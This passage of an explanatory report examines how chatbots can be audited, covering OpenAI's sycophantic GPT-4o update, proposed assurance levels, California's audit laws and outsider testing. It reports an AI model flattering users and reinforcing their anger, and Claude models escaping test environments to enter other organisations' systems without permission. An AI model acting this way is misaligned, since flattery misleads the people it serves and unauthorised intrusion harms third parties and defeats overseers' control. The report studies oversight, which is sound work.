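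Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. In 2023, leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. A 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, summarised in FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, found progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity, but more work to do on ways for outsiders to report problems and on public reporting of what systems can do. An approach that relies on companies' own disclosure depends most on this public reporting.

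### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it the following week because it was too sycophantic. The new version also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubt. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The problem arose in training, in which the model writes answers, an automated process scores them using several "reward signals", and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

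OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release. Automated tests covered chat performance, personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do and bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

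None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, already discouraged it. The automated results were good and trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impression and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

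More trial users would not have helped much, because a test that counts approval is likely to reward flattery instead of exposing it as a fault. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer flattering answers.

Outsiders then found the fault quickly. Over the weekend users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the chatbot's hidden instructions late on Sunday and started restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the hidden instructions from before and after the change. The earlier set told the model to match the user's "vibe".

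OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and the software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. In it, OpenAI described its training and checks and admitted that it had overruled the testers. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when users' ratings were good, and announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early.

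This is fairly good evidence for voluntary disclosure, because someone with an ordinary account could have shown that ChatGPT had started to flatter people but could not have discovered the new reward signal or the testers' unease. OpenAI's staff also sensed something wrong before any user did, which fits the argument from knowledge. But this didn't help, because the staff who sensed it could not stop the launch.

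A later *New York Times* investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, makes OpenAI's account look incomplete. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that trial users of the new version were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things such trials measure but had not mentioned this result. The company had also written that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but a reader of OpenAI's account would not have known about it.

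OpenAI had told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The version may have been more balanced than the withdrawn update, but the description probably reassured people more than it should have.

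An outside audit might well not have prevented any of this. An auditor who tested ChatGPT in January would have examined a different version, and one called in for the April update might have had only days to test it. But an auditor could have compared the Model Spec with the list of launch tests and noticed that a published rule had no test. That gap persisted across updates, so even a yearly audit could have found it. A test for that rule was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

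OpenAI published its explanation only after users had exposed the fault, so the episode is weak evidence of what companies do when no outsider has noticed a problem. Two later disclosures are better evidence. In 2025 OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and reported that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Outsiders could not have produced these figures and cannot check them.

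The other is the closest parallel from 2026, though it concerns hacking instead of influence. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Ordinary users could not have seen these events, so the companies were revealing something new to their customers. But the organisations whose systems were entered might have found out on their own, which gave the companies a reason to disclose first.

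In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said. Some users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company let paying customers use GPT-4o again until it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, as Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026) reported. OpenAI says it has fixed the excessive flattery, but users were still arguing about this in September 2026. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it answered, "I agree with part of that". When the reporter took the opposite position in a new conversation, it answered, "Broadly, yes". The difference might be mild flattery, or ChatGPT might have rated the second claim as more plausible, and the reporter's five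 small tests could not show which.

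## The case for professional audits modelled on financial audit

The AI industry's best argument for checking itself is that outsiders know too little about its systems. Supporters of professional audits would address this by letting outside auditors read test results, training records and notes of launch decisions in confidence, as accountants read a client's papers. The auditors could then publish only a conclusion.

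Brundage and colleagues published the fullest version of this idea in January 2026. Under their proposal, an auditor would verify an AI company's own claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal applies to companies whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best available, mainly those that keep their model weights private. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or work on insuring them, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. More auditing could bring these organisations business, so the authors' enthusiasm deserves the same caution as the Center for Audit Quality's.

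### What carries over from accounting

Brundage and colleagues borrow the accountants' distinction between error and fraud, because finding a company's mistakes takes much less work than finding what it is hiding. They also borrow the practice of examining both a figure and the controls behind it. For a chatbot, that means re-running the company's tests, finding out who can stop a launch, and checking whether the company follows its own launch rules. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

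They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. A similar body for AI could revoke an auditor's credentials, or have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to check whether their conclusions match.

Other parts of the proposal have no close equivalent in accounting. Annual accounts describe a past year, but a chatbot can change the day after its audit. Each conclusion would therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse if any of them changed materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a new release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would track the chatbot's behaviour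 in between. This answers the objection that a yearly audit would reach the public after most users had moved to another version. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be before a conclusion lapses.

They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, since an audit can be right about one product and misleading about the rest. A company could submit its safest chatbot for audit while a version adapted for one large customer caused harm.

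### Four levels of assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
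| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team tests one system through an API, a connection that lets a program send it thousands of questions. The team can compare several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block certain questions and answers. It sees a few internal documents and interviews key staff, but otherwise relies largely on what the company tells it. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Accountants make similar negative statements when they give limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields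 would not call such work an audit. They consider METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first examples.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, reads launch checklists and decision records, examines samples of the system's logs, and interviews staff in several departments to learn whether practice matches policy. It also confirms that the model it tested is the one in use. An audit like this can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. It could still miss a problem outside its samples, and it could miss a determined cover-up because the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

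At AAL-3, several auditors stay for years. They have full access to the models' internal workings, can examine any system or decision, and follow major choices as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Their conclusions still depend on the monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for cases where the company, or a government behind it, may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and the computing hardware keeps records that are hard to alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

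They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every company near the frontier, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best. The top two levels need more research and trials first.

These recommendations are less demanding than financial audit in one important respect, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes good faith. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance on a company's accounts has to look for material fraud as well as honest error. Under AAL-2, a company that forged its records as thoroughly as Philip Musica did at McKesson & Robbins might well pass.

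### From safety to influence

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and what Brundage and colleagues call "emergent social phenomena". The last group includes emotional dependence on chatbots, psychosis that they induce or worsen, and their assistance with self-harm. Large disinformation campaigns count as misuse. Political slant, hidden advertising and everyday flattery have no clear place in the scheme, which concentrates on severe harm traceable to a company's actions. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose audits of slower social changes, but they did not design the scheme to cover such changes.

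Extending audits to influence would require different tests. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, an auditor removes the safeguards and looks for a single success, since one usable recipe for a nerve agent is strong evidence that it can. A single flattering answer is weak evidence, so an auditor of flattery or political slant has to estimate how often either occurs in ordinary conversations, with the same hidden instructions, memory and advertising that users have.

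Some of that evidence can only come from real conversations, and under the proposal auditors first get samples of logs at AAL-2. AAL-1 may therefore be too weak for many claims about influence, even where it is good enough for a claim about hacking. The logs also contain a lot of private information, so auditors would need strict limits on what they could read and copy.

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, illustrates what each level might add. An AAL-1 auditor who thought to test for flattery would probably have found it, but might never have learned that OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update. At AAL-2, interviews and launch records could have revealed that OpenAI had overruled those testers. Only an AAL-3 auditor would have been following the decision as OpenAI made it.

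The auditor would also need psychologists and survey researchers more than experts on biological weapons. Careful questioning can show that a chatbot produces slanted answers, but showing that those answers change what people believe takes experiments with human participants, like those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

The choice of companies would have to change too. The proposal covers general-purpose AI systems, so it leaves out recommendation feeds, however many people they influence. It also leaves out companies that build a product on someone else's model without extending what the model can do, which could exclude some companion apps. An audit scheme for influence would do better to select companies by how many people use their products and what they use them for.

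### The attorneys general's letter

State officials had asked for audits of influence before the paper appeared. On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and several makers of companion chatbots. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of four who led the effort, said the group wanted commitments by 16 January 2026.

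In their letter, the attorneys general asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, along with safety tests, recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings and named executives responsible for the problem. The letter created no new legal duty. The law firm Fox Rothschild explained that the attorneys general were pointing to existing state laws, such as those against defective products and deceptive practices.

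Storyboard18 reported that the letter suggested academic or civil society groups as auditors, and that they should be free to examine systems before release without the company's prior approval. A university group working on those terms would be more independent than a firm the company hires, but it would not automatically have the professional duties or supervision that Brundage and colleagues want. The letter was also aimed at behaviour that is difficult to measure. Fox Rothschild describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". From that description, an auditor would know what to look for but not how much of it is too much.

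### California's three laws

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on AI audits in two days. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover auditors, while SB 1119 requires audits of certain chatbots. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

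The first law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors may charge market rates, but their fee cannot depend on the result. They must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation for misconduct. But the law does not require anyone to have an audit, so it sets no schedule for audits. Applicants also propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two designated auditors could judge the same chatbot by different measures.

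The version of SB 813 in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have protected companies from lawsuits over harm caused by a certified AI system. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. This is probably an improvement, because a company that could get full immunity through certification would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

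AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or carries out audits of an AI system's compliance with California law must first register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors cannot have a financial interest in the company that would impair their judgement, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. They cannot audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

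The registered auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require publication. The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the state's attorney general, after notice and a chance to correct the violation. Licensed accountants instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. AB 1405 sets no schedule or criteria for AI systems. Those come from the state law that the audit is about.

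SB 1119 is the first of the three to specify which AI systems need an audit and what the auditor should examine. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using an AI chatbot. It applies to companion chatbots that accept users under 18, but defines a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than how the company markets it. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) therefore expect SB 1119 to also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

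The criteria are the law's own requirements, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Some are easy to check. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and cannot receive push notifications. Others require judgement, such as the requirement that companies take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The law therefore requires auditors to consider sycophancy, at least toward children.

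The auditor reports on whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, not how often the chatbot flatters children. The law gives the auditor access to the necessary documents and requires the report to cover the tests run on the safeguards, but it does not explicitly require the auditor to run any. An auditor who did the minimum could repeat Price Waterhouse's mistake of checking the company's papers only against each other.

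Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public launch if that is later, with another due every two years. A major change also requires an audit beforehand if the company's risk assessment shows an increased danger to children, so an early audit depends on the company's own judgement.

The company receives the full report. It must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and post a shorter one on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the report only for cause, possibly with redactions, and must keep it confidential. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, would have required yearly audits under rules written by the attorney general. The attorney general would have received every report and could have given qualified researchers access to it. Parents will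 instead read the company's summary of what the auditor found, though the bank in the warehouse example would not accept such a summary from the wholesaler.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main safety requirements, but not over a missing audit.

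The first Adam's Law audits are due on the day AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors begins. An audit finished in 2028 to meet that deadline could therefore come from an auditor not yet subject to AB 1405's detailed independence rules. SB 1119 has a backup set of such rules, but they would have taken effect only if AB 1405 had failed. The first round of audits is therefore left with the general requirement that the auditor be an independent third party.

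### Cost, auditors and standards

The usual objections are that AI audits would cost too much, that too few people could do them, and that no standards exist to audit against. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost money, though they expect automation to lower the cost. They also argue that careless companies gain an advantage if only careful ones pay for audits, so insurance, government purchasing and perhaps legal requirements should eventually extend audits to the whole industry.

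Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of large companies. Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032. If an audit cost $1 million, roughly the price of AAL-2, the smallest company that needs one would spend 0.2% of one year's revenue on it, or 0.1% a year if the cost were spread over two years. A start-up earning $2 million a year would spend half a year's revenue on the same audit. The exemption spares start-ups this cost, but a small company can still run a chatbot that harms children. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, and many of them probably fall below the threshold. Minnis found that audits improved accounts most at smaller companies, and chatbot audits could also bring the most improvement there.

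An audit system also costs the public money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running the auditor registry under an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection, because the work needs people who understand AI, security and audit, and many of the AI experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest mixed teams, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility and brings in specialists. They also suggest training academics to do some of the work, creating an accreditation system, and regularly publishing estimates of how many good audits the field can manage, so that lawmakers do not demand more. The number of audits needed for Adam's Law looks manageable. Even if all 100 apps needed an audit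 every two years, there would be 50 a year, which about 17 teams could do if each audit took a team four months. Large accounting firms could supply the people, but auditing skills alone would not enable them to recognise unhealthy attachment in a 14-year-old's conversations.

The hardest problem is the lack of standards. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". That is true, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

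Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They would start with what is available, including companies' published commitments and existing laws, and have an oversight body improve the standards as auditors gain experience. Auditors examining influence could then check whether OpenAI follows its own rule against sycophancy, but they would have no common measure for comparing OpenAI with a competitor that had promised less.

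California could have begun to fill this gap, but in August 2026 lawmakers removed a proposed state commission and standards from SB 813. BSA welcomed the change, although its vice president had said that an audit without a standard would be meaningless. Its position is consistent if it wants international standards instead of Californian ones, but the change left auditors without the standards BSA had said audits need.

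Accountants audited American companies for years before their standards were complete. The McKesson & Robbins fraud later led them to attend stock counts routinely. This history supports starting AI audits before the standards are finished, but it also shows that early audits can be worth little to the people relying on them.

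## The case for uninvited testing and public inspection

A company that follows the White House accord or comes under Adam's Law will normally hire its own auditor and know when the auditor is coming. Some researchers think the company should control neither the choice of auditor nor the timing. They put more trust in academics, journalists and charities that test AI systems without asking the company, or in government examiners with a legal right to enter.

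### Where the idea comes from

American Airlines' booking system SABRE, launched in 1960, was an early case of a biased algorithm. Travel agents later used it to book flights on many airlines. American's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American's flights. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the top flight was often longer and more expensive than others. American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to gain this advantage, and in 1984 regulators ordered the operators of booking systems to disclose their ranking rules to anyone who asked.

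*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) used SABRE to argue that outsiders should test online platforms systematically. The travel agents could see a crude bias on their screens, but a subtle one shows up only across many searches. The paper proposed adapting the "audit study", which economists, not accountants, developed at the US housing department in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination. In one common version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies.

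Employers in a study of hiring discrimination must not know about it, or they might behave better than usual. As Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge, testing them secretly breaks the normal rule of informed consent and wastes the time of employers who have done nothing wrong. The ethical objection is weaker for a chatbot, because secret testing uses only a little of the company's computing power. But a housing study usually estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords without singling anyone out, while researchers who test a chatbot usually accuse one named company, which may be well equipped to take legal action.

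Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as organic food, nursing homes and company accounts. They concluded that an audit may be practically no different from a self-check if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. They would prefer a regulator to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay it. They also cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. An AI company could likewise improve its system temporarily when it expects an audit.

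### How outsiders test

The simplest method is to write a list of questions and decide in advance what a good answer to each must contain. Testers ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and repeat it because the answer can vary. They save the answers with their dates and have them graded by someone who doesn't know which product each one came from. To look for political slant, they might ask the same question as a supporter of each party, keeping every other detail the same.

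Testers can use scripts to question AI systems on a large scale. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 questions about public services with government guidance. A University of Copenhagen team tested 27 models with 200 wordings for each of 155 topics and collected about 1.7 million answers, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement*.

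Researchers can test a feed or chatbot that adapts to its user by creating simulated users, often called "sock puppets". A script run from a blank account reveals little about such a system. The researchers open several accounts that differ in one respect, such as apparent age or politics, and give each a history of searches and clicks that fits. After checking that the platform has detected the difference, they make the same request from every account at the same time. Two identical accounts help to show how much the results vary by chance. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) used simulated users of this kind and explains how to train and verify them.

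But simulated users do not fall in love with a companion chatbot or ask it about a real divorce. To study those conversations, researchers need data from real people. Volunteers can install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screens, or export their chat histories and remove anything they want to keep private. The researchers then compare what different people saw. The weakness is that volunteers choose whether to take part, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be especially unlikely to hand over the transcripts.

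Outsiders can also compare products and find patterns that users of a single product would miss. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, asked four AI tools about current affairs. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers, according to City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources*. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers. The comparison could not establish why. The Guardian has licensing deals with some AI companies, and the BBC has objected to unauthorised use of its reporting, but only the companies know how much either fact affected the answers.

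### The broadcasters' test of news answers

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the broadcasters did not choose them to trick the assistants. Finland's broadcaster took part in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. After refusals, technical failures and absences among the graders, 2,709 remained.

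The graders were 271 journalists who did not know which assistant had written each answer. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, which is close to what auditors mean by materiality. Each broadcaster's project team then checked all the significant faults its journalists had recorded.

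| Assistant | Answers with any significant fault | Answers with a significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Across all four assistants, 45% of answers had at least one significant fault. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and included links to pages that did not support what the assistant had written. Only 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies, and the assistants were almost level on this measure, at 18% to 22%. In one answer, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster both that Francis was the current pope and that he had died in April.

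The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among its own answers, the share with a significant fault fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large for chance to explain easily. However, the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, which probably made the second round look worse. But the broadcasters chose the second set of questions further in advance, so it contained fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants. The assistants probably did improve, but it is uncertain by how much.

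The broadcasters also changed the conditions in ways that ordinary users would not. They began each question by asking the assistant to use their own reporting, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. They also had a stake in the results, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names stopped graders from favouring one company, but graders could still have been too hard on all four. Grading some human-written news summaries in the same way would have given readers a useful comparison.

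Because the broadcasters published their method, others could try it. A Polish readership research organisation presented a replication in January 2026 with similar results (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). However, uninvited tests can go out of date as easily as yearly audits. Human grading is slow, and ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the first results came out. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still using the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*).

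### Newer tests and companies' responses

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started testing more often. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. Most answers were accurate and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic topics, but some changed from day to day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gave examples of errors that a test on a single day could have missed. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly gave the women's victory in 2025 on some days and answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

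Testers can also try to provoke mistakes. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR also checked ordinary search results, which left the falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above those results did so most often.

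Google objected that such questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary users are misled, but it matters less if the question is whether a foreign government can plant a story in AI answers. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had shared with Microsoft. That protects people who ask those questions, but anyone who repeated the test with the same list would overestimate the improvement, so testers need to keep some questions secret.

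Other testers have reached much harsher verdicts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and judged that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The first figure is higher because it also counts bias and choice of sources, and outside testers are free to choose their own criteria. A company's own auditor would at least have to justify its criteria to someone, whereas a critic can publish whichever figure attracts the most attention.

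The larger problem is that outsiders can see only part of the evidence. The EBU asked every question in a new conversation, so its test could not have detected flattery that builds up over months. Donated chats help a little, but they cannot replace internal records like those OpenAI used for its disclosures about flattery and emotional attachment.

### Access and legal protection

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines. The first covers information that is already public, such as posts and view counts, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. The second covers internal data. A researcher must apply to a national regulator and show that the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or mental health. The researcher must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of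 commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

This second route opened in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large, so it excludes any chatbot that is not part of one. It also relies on companies to hand over complete files, though a researcher could check for omissions by comparing the files with data donated by users.

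Collecting such donations can be risky. Raji and colleagues list legal threats against outsiders, including a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising and a threat from Instagram against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Sandvig and several others sued the US government in 2016 because they feared prosecution for research that broke websites' terms of service. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking those terms was not in itself a crime under the anti-hacking law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the account.

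In 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two "safe harbours". Companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions hardly needs this protection, but testing with scripts or simulated users often breaks a company's terms. However, a tester who sends 50,000 questions looks much like a rival collecting answers to train its own model. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for testers, which would solve part of this problem. Companies can withdraw a voluntary promise, so a law would protect testers better.

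### Examiners with a right to enter

Governments could send in their own examiners. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) supported independent audits but added that they "do not derogate from the importance of regulatory inspection". It recommended that federal agencies require both audits and inspections for high-risk AI, as needed. The agency mainly had in mind systems that threaten people's rights or safety, which would include some, but not all, of the systems that influence what people believe and do.

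Bank supervision is a possible model. A large American bank has an outside auditor for its accounts, but it also answers to government examiners whom it cannot choose or dismiss. The examiners can demand records, question staff and order changes, and at the largest banks some work on site all year. Examiners with similar powers over AI companies could fill the main gaps in uninvited testing by inspecting launch records and reading samples of real conversations under a duty of secrecy.

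The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the risk of relying on either private auditors or government examiners. The accounting firm KPMG had given the bank's accounts a clean opinion 14 days earlier. Examiners knew more about the bank's weaknesses but were too slow to force changes, and the Federal Reserve's later review counted 31 unresolved warnings. Depositors did not know about the warnings because examination findings are confidential. An examiner's confidential report on a chatbot would likewise give the public no assurance unless the government published at least a conclusion.

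Examiners also need to know what to look for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) found little agreement on what such an inspection should involve. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences in accuracy between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers had shown that they existed. It then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

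The most serious objection is political, because an examiner of chatbots might have to judge answers about the politicians who appointed the examiner, while a bank examiner judges whether a bank can pay its debts. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from four American companies after some of their chatbots reportedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Financial supervision has raised the same concern. In 2024, the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed banks and insurers to cut ties with it because of its views on guns.

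Outside testers, such as newspapers, cannot fine a company or close it down, so it seems safer to leave judgements about a chatbot's political slant to them. Examiners would then check only whether the company's published statements are true and whether it follows its own procedures. Even then, an examiner could choose to investigate only companies whose chatbots had annoyed the government, and a company might soften its chatbot's answers to avoid an investigation.

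## The case that audits would reassure without informing

Sceptics expect formal audits to make the public worry less about chatbots and feeds without knowing any more about them. People who favour paid auditors, uninvited testers or government examiners disagree about who should check AI systems, but they all expect the checks to inform the public.

### Checking the paperwork

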